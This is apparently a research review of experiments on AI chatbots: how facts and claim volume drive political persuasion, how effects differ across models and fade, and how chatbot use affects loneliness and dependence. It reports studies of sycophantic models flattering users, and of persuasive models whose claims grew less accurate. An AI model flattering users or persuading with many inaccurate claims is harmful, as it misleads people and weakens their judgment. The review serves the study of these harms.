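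The researchers then varied factors that might make a model more persuasive. Giving it personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. Models given ten times as much computing power in their initial training were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also compared eight prompts based on theories of persuasion, including ones that told the model to tell stories or appeal to the listener's morals. The most effective prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

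To find out why, they counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. With the information prompt, the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Telling one model to make things up increased its false claims further but did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a by-product of producing so many claims.

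This evidence is weaker than one might expect from the numbers of participants. Researchers randomized which prompt a model received, but not how many claims it then made. A prompt that asks for facts can also change the tone and length of a reply, which could themselves affect opinion. Across the eight prompts, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect.

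Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, took the opposite approach by instructing some models in Canada and Poland to avoid facts and evidence. Participants talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election, then placed themselves on a 100-point scale between the two. The table gives the gap between people who talked to a model supporting one candidate and people who talked to a model supporting the other, so each conversation moved people by roughly half that amount.

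| Election | Participants | Gap with the standard prompt | Gap without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canada, federal, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, president, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

Removing facts cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland. Polish supporters of Karol Nawrocki who heard a fact-free case for him moved 3.3 points towards his opponent. In Canada, the standard prompt worked about equally well with every model tested (from the GPT, DeepSeek and Llama families), although the comparisons were too imprecise to rule out differences of several points. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, conversations raised support among 99 strong opponents by about 15 points relative to a control group.

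These results, which come from different countries and different kinds of political choice, are consistent with information being the mechanism. The small American effect may be too. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about, and most Americans must have known a fair amount about Donald Trump by the autumn of 2024. But the mechanism only helped explain the difference between the American and Canadian figures afterwards. Nobody had predicted the American figure from the Canadian one, as a safety claim would have required.

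Chen and colleagues raise a further problem with experiments that remove facts. A model barred from using facts might become a worse conversationalist in general, and part of the drop in persuasion would then come from that rather than from the missing information.

The evidence is less consistent for another proposed link, between interactivity and persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation moved opinion by about 3 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies in which interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

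### Slowing the model down

A later experiment intervened on the middle of the chain without forbidding facts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included crowd workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. On average, AI was more persuasive than each of these groups. The debaters did best, and they improved after practising against the AI that had beaten them. They then moved opinion by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, still 4.1 points less than the AI.

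The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken a minute and a half to do it, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. So the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed in some conversations. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. Participants also rated the restricted AI lower, mostly on how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much, and they rated it as more human.

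This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers randomly chose which conversations had the limit. It still doesn't isolate the effect of facts, since the limit also removed most of the words and made people wait. When the researchers put claims and words into the same statistical model, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion, but that comparison is again observational.

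The same team also tested whether AI could get people to act. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. This may matter because earlier research found that conversations dense with facts were less effective at producing political action.

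### The same prompt in other models

By this point a researcher might reasonably have predicted that telling any capable model to use facts would make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues had already tested that prediction, using the same information prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues. Study 1, in August 2025, had 12,988 American participants and four models. Study 2, in November, had 6,157 participants and four models, three of them new. Participants discussed either the minimum wage or college tuition rates for illegal immigrants. The plain prompt asked the model to persuade without advising it how.

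With all models combined, the information prompt had no detectable advantage in either study. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the share of participants who took the model's side. They can't be compared with the points in the earlier experiments, which measured average agreement on a scale.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | | | |
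| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| **Study 2** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

Chen and colleagues say the prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT substantially less so. The evidence for the reduction is much stronger than the evidence for the increases. In Study 1 each figure has a standard error of a little over one point, so the gains of less than one point for Claude and Grok could easily be chance. The fall for GPT-4.1 is more than two and a half times its own standard error, if the estimates for the two prompts are treated as independent. Study 2's figures are less precise because they allow for variation between issues and between directions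 of argument, but they show a larger fall for GPT-5 than Study 1 does for GPT-4.1.

In the British experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were most persuasive with this same prompt, so its effect in Study 1 is not a fixed trait of OpenAI's models. The model, country, issues and measure of opinion all differed between those experiments and Study 1, so nobody can say how much of the reversal is due to the model. Within Study 1, however, participants faced the same issues and were randomly assigned to models, and the prompt still affected GPT-4.1 and Claude differently.

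Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. The information prompt increased every model's use of sources, evidence and numbers. GPT-5 therefore followed the prompt, but it persuaded about half as many people. Someone using comparative process tracing to compare the models at the evidence stage would have found them alike and wrongly predicted that the prompt would make GPT-5 more persuasive.

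The prediction fails because a prompt can alter a conversation in many ways at once, and some of them affect the reader's opinion without involving facts. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 made an unusual number of calls to action, such as urging people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of these calls, whereas the prominence of evidence had almost no association with opinion change. If the information prompt replaced something effective with facts, the total effect could be negative even though facts help. Suppose ten extra claims add 3 points of persuasion, as the British estimate would imply, and the prompt also removes something that added 7 points. Persuasion then falls by 4 points, even though the mechanism that Hackenburg and colleagues identified still operates.

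Chen and colleagues do not treat these associations as causal. A chatbot may urge someone to sign a petition because that person already sounds convinced. They also measured how prominent evidence was in a conversation rather than counting claims, so the near-zero association does not directly contradict the British result. People may also find facts less convincing in the way GPT-5 presents them, which would be a difference in Khosrowi's γ. The data can't separate these explanations.

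The later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, which included a newer GPT model, don't settle the matter either. In the contests over political opinion, the researchers gave every AI persuader the information prompt. The results show that models with this prompt can beat expert humans, but not whether some of them would have done even better with a different prompt.

A second result from Chen and colleagues shows that a reassuring comparison can quickly become outdated. An earlier study by the same group, using Claude 3.5, had found no significant difference between AI and campaign advertisements. In Study 1, the chatbots raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 points, and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. Participants in the same experiment watched the advertisement, so this comparison did not need a borrowed estimate, as the minimum-wage comparison did. Grok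 4, the least persuasive of the four chatbots on this issue, still raised support more than the advertisement did.

Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability have made models much more persuasive. That may be right, but they did not retest Claude 3.5 alongside the newer models, and capability does not explain how the models ranked in Study 1. They report that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a difficult test of expert knowledge, yet it was among the least persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues had found that later training could matter more than model size. For a safety claim, the cause matters less than the fact that "no more persuasive than an advertisement", a fair description of one model in one experiment, would have been false of the models available within months.

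So the information mechanism is probably real. Several teams have found it, though some share members, and slowing the AI down weakened both the supposed cause and the effect. How much it contributes depends on the model and on what else the model does to persuade people.

### Which stages are cheap to compare

Someone who has tested one model and wants to know about another can separate the steps in the chain that occur in the model from those that occur in the person. The model's steps are easy to test. A company can check whether the new model will carry out a request to persuade. Almost every model currently does, and Chen and colleagues recorded one refusal, by Claude, in Study 2. The company can also count words, checkable claims, false claims and calls to action over thousands of conversations. Automated counting seems good enough for this, since GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87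 with those of professional fact-checkers. The human side of the conversation is harder to supply. Simulated users cost almost nothing but may not reply as people would, so a sensible company would check them against a few hundred real conversations.

Such a comparison is better at showing that a model needs testing than at showing that it is safe. If the new model makes three times as many claims as one already known to be persuasive, that is a good reason to test it before release. If it makes fewer claims, it may be persuading people in some other way. In Study 2, GPT-5 with the plain prompt tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the information prompt as the most persuasive combination of model and prompt. GPT-5 put less emphasis on evidence with the plain prompt than with the information prompt, so a screening test that measured only facts would have ranked GPT-5's results under the two prompts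 in the wrong order.

The next stage is how readers judge the text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned, and both ratings fell when the AI slowed down. These ratings are quick to collect and closer to the outcome than a count of claims, but they are not independent of it, since people who have just changed their minds may rate the arguments highly for that reason.

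By this stage, it would cost little more to ask people for their opinion on the issue as well. In Study 1, the standard error for each model on each issue was about 1.3 points, small enough to distinguish two models that differ by about 4. A company that can afford such a study should measure the new model's immediate effect directly, and need not rely on an argument about mechanisms. The circle is not an objection here, because the experiment is cheap and does no obvious lasting harm, but it is a problem for outcomes that take months to appear or that researchers cannot ethically produce.

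Persistence is one of these slow outcomes. Comparing mechanisms might help here, because forgetting happens in the person and may depend less on the model. In the British experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the figure at about a third for the American election experiment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size.

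If a new model moves opinion by 20 points on the day and its effect fades at the same rate, about 3 points should remain several months later. The interval around the 1.9 runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so the forecast ranges from about half a point to 5 points. The forecast also assumes that the rate of fading doesn't depend on how the model persuaded people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had thought it might, because opinions adopted without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, and long, rapid messages leave little time for scrutiny. In their data the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans'. But all their AI persuaders argued with facts, so the result offers little guidance about a model that persuades in some other way.

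## The choice of comparison, with dependence as the test

In the persuasion experiments, the alternative to the chatbot was easy to name: no conversation, an advertisement or a skilled debater. It is much harder to name for loneliness and dependence, because someone who didn't spend the evening talking to a chatbot might have phoned a sister, watched videos, gone to bed early or opened a different chatbot. Researchers have to choose what the control group does, and that choice can determine whether the chatbot looks harmful.

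### Why an effect needs a named alternative

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, an essay from mid-2026, Tappin argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on the alternative, because the alternative determines one of the two potential outcomes that define the effect. If the alternative changes, the effect can shrink, disappear or change sign, even if the chatbot and its users stay the same.

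Tappin's main example is a study of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. People who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25 percent more convinced they were in the right and about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply.

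If we accept that the changes are harmful, these results are good evidence that a flattering chatbot has worse effects than an unflattering one, but much weaker evidence that it has worse effects than the advice people already get. In one experiment, the unflattering model had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Few people take their quarrels to such an adviser. They are more likely to tell a spouse or a friend, who may well take their side.

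In the experiment with real conflicts, the flattering model raised conviction by 1.03 points. If that was a 25 percent increase, conviction averaged about 4.1 with the unflattering model and 5.1 with the flattering one. The table adds invented scores for two other advisers.

| Alternative | Conviction of being right | Effect of the flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Unflattering chatbot (from the study) | 4.1 | +1.0 |
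| Stranger on a forum (invented) | 4.6 | +0.5 |
| Loyal friend (invented) | 5.6 | −0.5 |

If friends were really this loyal, people who took their quarrels to the flattering chatbot instead would become less sure of themselves.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although AI had written all the replies. The label made no significant difference to conviction or willingness to make amends. This hints that flattery from humans has similar effects, so the effect of replacing friends with chatbots may depend mainly on which of them flatters more. The study did not measure how much friends flatter. It found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly strangers on the internet. For one of its three datasets, the researchers chose 2,000 Reddit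 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by construction. The chatbots' rate on those posts was 51 percent.

Tappin thinks the study is well designed for the narrower question of how the two versions of the model compare, which a company needs to answer when deciding whether to train the flattery out. A government asking whether the spread of chatbots has made people worse at apologizing needs to compare chatbot use with whatever people would otherwise have done.

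### One chatbot against several alternatives

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports experiments that deliberately varied what the chatbot was compared with. In one, participants spent 15 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. By Tappin's account, loneliness fell by roughly the same amount after the chatbot and the stranger, and did not fall after YouTube or silence. Tappin calls the study distinctly imperfect and points out that it did not compare the chatbot with friends or family.

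A chatbot did worse than a human partner in a longer trial. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* followed 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks the students texted daily with a chatbot, texted with another student or kept a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted with another student became less lonely, although the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. However, the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the paired students had first met briefly in person and might have hoped to meet a wider circle of friends, so the chatbot was compared with more than a stranger's messages.

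Whether a chatbot counts as habit-forming also depends on the alternative. After the study, students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine, and journal writers were the least likely. By that measure, the chatbot was more habit-forming than a journal and less so than a classmate. In the companion trial, word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. People keep up friendships too, and that doesn't make friendship dangerous, so a claim about dependence also needs some reason to think that continuing is bad for them.

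Sometimes the comparison condition is itself harmful. Tappin describes a four-week trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment. Symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved more in people who used it than in people on a waiting list for it. But some research suggests that being on a waiting list makes symptoms worse, which would make the chatbot look better than it is. The publicity also suggested that Therabot rivalled human therapists, although the control group had no therapy. A waiting list is still the right comparison for someone who faces months of waiting.

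### Five trials that ask different questions

Five large trials from 2025 and 2026 appear to give conflicting results on whether AI is bad for people's social and emotional lives. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, varied the form and topic of conversations with ChatGPT. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how warm and personal a model was. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked people to start having personal conversations with AI every day, while Zhao and colleagues paid people to stop using AI. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, offered a therapy app to women in distress.

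| Trial | Who | What researchers assigned | Compared with | How long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people | Text or voice, and type of topic | Other forms and topics, all with ChatGPT | Four weeks | No significant effects of condition |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, plus 1,506 who had one conversation | A warmer model | A colder version of the same model | Four weeks | More attachment, no discernible effect on emotional or social health |
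| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | A personal conversation with AI every day | Carrying on as usual | 28 days | More loneliness, less life satisfaction |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users | Two weeks without AI assistants | One day without them | Two weeks, with a survey two weeks later | Loneliness down by 0.10 standard deviations |
| Angelucci and colleagues | 1,964 Mexican women in distress | Free access to a therapy app | Access six months later | Six months | Mental health better by 0.29 standard deviations |

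All five results can be correct. The trials cover adding a use of AI, removing AI, changing its design and offering it as treatment, so none replicates or refutes another. An average of the five estimates would be meaningless because the trials don't all compare the same treatment with the same alternative.

Fang and colleagues assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial could not have shown whether using it makes people lonelier than not using it. The null result also does not rule out differences between the three forms of conversation. With about 327 people in each group, a difference between two groups would have a margin of error of roughly 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.09 after a good adjustment for earlier scores.

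The trial is better known for finding that participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Fortune (2025) opened its report by suggesting that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier. That may be true, but participants partly chose how much they used the chatbot, so this correlation has no more protection against confounding than one from an ordinary survey. Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots. Hedrih (2026) describes a year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries that found signs that it does, and that chatbot use may then make loneliness worse.

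Suppose half the participants score 7 for loneliness and chat for 30 minutes a day, the other half score 4 and chat for 10 minutes, and the chatbot affects nobody. The heavy users will be three points lonelier than the light users. Analysts could remove this gap by adjusting for loneliness at the start, but that would not account for a participant whose relationship ends in the second week, making her both lonelier and more inclined to chat. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomize something that changes the amount of use, such as a daily time limit.

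Kirk and colleagues varied the design more. They made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. The coldest version was formal and impersonal, while the warmest joked, disclosed things about itself and claimed to have lived experiences. Each participant talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

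Compared with colder versions, warmer ones increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their wish for future AI companionship by about as much. Moderately warm versions had the largest effects. People also found the warmer versions more engaging, but this advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues treat wanting the AI more while liking it less as a sign of dependence. Of all participants, 23 percent showed that pattern, and about one more person showed it for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one.

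Average emotional health was the same with warm and cold versions, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. That is precise enough to support a safety claim with d set at 0.05, which neither the companion trial nor the deactivation experiment could support. But the alternative in that claim must be a colder chatbot. If every version damaged emotional health by 0.3 standard deviations, the difference between them would still be zero.

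Another result in the same study depends on the comparison. Kirk and colleagues also randomized the topic, and people who discussed emotional matters finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, the emotional group was no worse off (a difference of 0.01), while the political group was better off by 0.09. Daily emotional conversations therefore looked mildly harmful when compared with daily political ones, but not when compared with a single conversation. The second comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to talk for a month or only once. The paper also reports an interval of 0.08 to 0.25 for the 0.09 difference, which is so lopsided that one of the numbers may be a misprint.

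**Adding a daily conversation.** Fréget and colleagues let participants choose their own AI tool and asked them to discuss personal matters with it at least once a day. The control group carried on as usual. After 28 days, those with the daily task were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that they still found the conversations pleasant.

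People in the control group did whatever they would have done anyway, including any AI use they already had, which is close to the alternative Tappin recommends. The treatment was less natural, because people talked about their feelings every day at the researchers' request. Four weeks of dwelling on personal problems might lower someone's mood even if she did it in a paper diary. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the study's analysis plan, describes both this rumination mechanism and one in which the AI helps people cope, but does not predict which would have the stronger effect. A diary group would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the topic.

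The trial is therefore strong evidence against recommending daily personal chats with AI to the general public as a cure for loneliness, but weaker evidence about people who already choose to have such chats. About 8,000 people were expected to finish, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically clear effect could still be quite small.

**Offering treatment.** The women in the trial by Angelucci and colleagues had responded to advertisements about emotional well-being and had at least mild symptoms of distress. The trial tested Mindsurf, an app with a mood diary, guided exercises and a chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural therapy techniques. Its maker restricts the chatbot to mental health and has professionals review some conversations. Women with access to the app were up to 27 percent less likely to have severe symptoms and 35 percent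 more likely to have seen a psychotherapist in the previous month.

This benefit and the harm in France don't imply that the true effect lies somewhere between them, because the trials tested different products on different people. The Mexican women wanted help and had few other ways of getting it, while the French participants came from a general survey panel. It is also somewhat unclear what the app in Mexico was compared with, because the control group had to wait six months for it, and waiting may have affected them, as it may have affected the people waiting for Therabot.

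### Removing is not the reverse of adding

The French trial and the deactivation experiment changed different kinds of AI use, though their results seem to fit together well, since adding AI increased loneliness and removing it reduced loneliness. In France, participants added conversations about their personal lives, while the ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues studied mostly gave up help with practical tasks. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 percent of these users, and only about 3 percent of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

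Some of these users turned to people when they lost the AI. In written comments at the end, about 8 percent described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for something they would otherwise have asked an AI. The long-abstinence group also met more people in person, by 0.18 standard deviations. These changes could have happened without rumination playing any part, so either trial's explanation could be wrong without casting doubt on the other's.

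Even when people add and remove exactly the same thing, the two effects need not be equal and opposite. Past use can leave something behind, such as a habit, a skill or a friendship that has lapsed. A simple model separates this residue from the effect of present use:

outcome = aU + bR

U is 1 if the person uses the system now and 0 if not. R is the residue of past use, a is the effect of present use, and b is the effect of each unit of residue. Giving the system to a new user changes their outcome by a, plus b times the residue that builds up during the trial. Taking it from an established user removes the effect of present use, but removes the residue's effect only to the extent that the residue fades before the trial ends. For example, if present use adds 0.05 standard deviations of loneliness and the residue adds another 0.10, giving someone the system raises loneliness by 0.15, but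 a two-week removal in which no residue fades lowers it by only 0.05.

The clearest evidence of such an asymmetry comes from social media. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 American users of X in the summer of 2023. Users could choose between an algorithmic feed of posts X selected for them and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers recorded which feed each person already used, then paid them to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. This produced two experiments, one that tested switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and another that tested switching it off for the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

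Switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If switching it off reversed this effect, the index should have moved by about −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, with an interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 calculated from its p-value, so a full reversal is very unlikely. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected party loyalty or hostility between parties.

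Gauthier and colleagues found a plausible way for the algorithm's effects to persist. People who turned it off still followed the accounts it had led them to. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

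The weak point in this explanation is that the researchers randomly assigned the feed people used during the study, but not the one they had used before it. People who had already been using the chronological feed had rejected X's default, and they were slightly older and more likely to have a college degree. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics. But they acknowledge that people who like to be in control might both choose a chronological feed and react differently to new content.

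To avoid this problem, researchers could randomize both steps among the same people, giving a system to some new users and later taking it away from half of them. Angelucci and colleagues did something close to this. Introducing the app improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations. After three months, they randomly chose which of the women with the app would keep it for another three. Keeping it increased total use by 39 percent, but the researchers detected no further benefit, so removing the app did no measurable damage. The women had apparently learned routines for sleep and stress that they could follow without it. Removal also took little away from many of them because they had already stopped using the app, with only 36 percent active after two months.

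If a company removes a companion feature from existing users for two weeks and finds no change in their loneliness, it can't conclude that the feature never made anyone lonely, because friendships that lapsed over a year are unlikely to recover in two weeks. For the same reason, the deactivation experiment may understate the loneliness that AI assistants have caused. The larger effect among people who had held accounts for longer is consistent with a lasting effect of past use, though it has other possible explanations.

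The experiment could also overstate the harm, because people who suddenly lose a tool may make an unusual effort to see others that doesn't last. No such fading appeared within the two weeks, and the gap between the groups in daily social interactions widened. Some of the benefit two weeks later may have come from continued restraint, since the long-abstinence group reported still using AI less than the control group did. ChatGPT records shared by some participants pointed in the same direction, but the differences were not statistically significant.

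### The Meta trial and its changing control condition

The difference between adding and removing also helps explain a null result from a study of the 2020 American election. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that the political scientist Andrew Guess and 16 other academics worked with researchers at Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the usual algorithmic one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

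Gauthier and colleagues point out that the trial only tested switching an algorithm off, among people who had already had time to follow the accounts it promoted. It therefore doesn't show that feed algorithms have little effect on politics, as some readers concluded. Their own experiment on X also found no effect from switching the algorithm off. They add that people who gave up Facebook altogether for a study in 2018 became less polarized. Leaving a platform removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm, so we would expect this result if those accounts sustain the algorithm's effect. This is not proof, since Meta's platforms differ from X, and the algorithm on X in 2023 may have reflected its owner's preferences.

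A separate dispute concerns what the Meta trial's control group saw. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so the control condition, Facebook's usual feed, changed partway through. Guess and colleagues had written that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but their article did not report the emergency changes.

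This criticism applies most to the finding that untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy content's share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 percent in the months after the election. They conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the reported difference.

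By a rough calculation, the emergency changes would explain only part of the algorithmic feed's advantage over the chronological one. If the chronological feed's untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's was about 59. If the changes caused the whole 24 percent drop and were in force throughout the trial, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. That is 22 percent less than the chronological feed, instead of 41 percent less. If the changes began on election day, they covered a little over half of the trial, and the difference would be about 32 percent. Both estimates assume that the changes did not affect the chronological feed. They are only a guide, because Bagchi and colleagues measured untrustworthiness differently from Guess and colleagues.

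Bagchi and colleagues say the changes affect the study's validity. The changes limit how far the results generalize, but chance still decided who got which feed, so the trial fairly compared the chronological feed with the algorithms Facebook ran that autumn. It is a mistake to call those algorithms "the Facebook algorithm" and apply the result to an ordinary month. The null result for political attitudes has the same limitation. If the emergency algorithm was unusually benign, replacing it with the chronological feed would have had different effects from replacing the normal one.

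A chatbot trial can go wrong in the same way whenever "usual ChatGPT" is the control condition, because OpenAI can change the product during the trial. Researchers who work without the company may not find out. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment independently of X, which avoided some worries about a company influencing research on itself. But they admit that X could have altered its algorithm without their knowledge, and for most participants they had to rely on self-reports of which feed they had used.

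### Finding out what AI replaces

If the right alternative for a claim about society is whatever people would otherwise have done, somebody has to find out what that is. The answer will usually be a mixture. For a given group of users, the average effect of a chatbot is

average effect = Σ<sub>c</sub> share(c) × effect relative to c

where share(c) is the proportion of users who would otherwise have done c. Suppose a chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations relative to watching videos alone, and raises it by 0.3 relative to seeing a friend. If 40 percent of users would otherwise have seen a friend, the average effect is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0. If 60 percent would have, the chatbot raises loneliness by 0.10 on average. The same two trials could therefore support opposite conclusions about two groups of customers.

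This is the reweighting formula with alternatives in place of age groups, and it has a similar weakness. A trial that assigns people at random to videos or friends measures the effect of each alternative across all its participants. But people who would have seen a friend anyway probably have better friends than the rest, and may lose more by staying at home with a chatbot.

Tappin wants much better descriptive evidence about the shares and suggests borrowing time-use diaries and repeated short surveys from social media research. Records of online activity miss what people would have done offline, and people often misremember or misjudge their own behaviour. Deactivation experiments can also help, because they show what people do without the AI. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, time spent working did not detectably change. In written comments, 42 percent of the abstainers described little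 or no change in their social lives, while about 9 percent attributed better interactions to having more free time or fewer distractions.

Even good estimates of the shares may become outdated, because widespread adoption changes the alternatives. Tappin imagines someone who would once have phoned a friend but now finds the friend busy with a chatbot. If the person's only alternative to using a chatbot is then spending the evening alone, a trial could find that the chatbot reduces loneliness, even though chatbots helped make the friend unavailable. Applying the European Union's AI Act will also require choosing a comparison, because the Act bans certain manipulative systems partly on the basis of what people would otherwise have decided.

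## Measured outcomes and the harms they stand for, with misinformation as the test

Even a trial with the right comparison can mislead if researchers measure the wrong outcome. Many harms that worry governments, such as a swung election or a patient who refuses treatment because of a false claim, are too slow, rare or dangerous to produce in an experiment. Researchers therefore rely on surrogate outcomes, which stand in for those harms. In AI trials the surrogate is usually an answer to a survey question.

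Suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack is a well-known example in medicine of a surrogate that failed. Heart attack patients who have frequent extra beats are more likely to die, and in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients in whom a drug had already done this, then randomly assigned them to either the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to a placebo, so the death rate was more than twice as high with the drugs.

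A treatment's effect on a harm has two parts:

effect on harm = k × (effect on surrogate) + effect by other routes

Here k is how much the harm changes when the treatment changes the surrogate by one unit. In CAST, the drugs apparently triggered lethal heart rhythms by another route, and this harm outweighed any benefit from suppressing the extra beats. A company that wants to use a surrogate to show that harm rises by no more than d must therefore know k and put a limit on the second term, and measuring the surrogate more precisely helps with neither.

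Construct validity, the match between a measure and what it is meant to represent, is a different requirement. The count of extra heartbeats in CAST had good construct validity because it did measure extra heartbeats, but it was a bad surrogate for death. AI trials can fail either requirement. A questionnaire about trust may not measure trust, and even a perfect measure of trust may not predict who will believe something false.

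### Opinions as a surrogate for action

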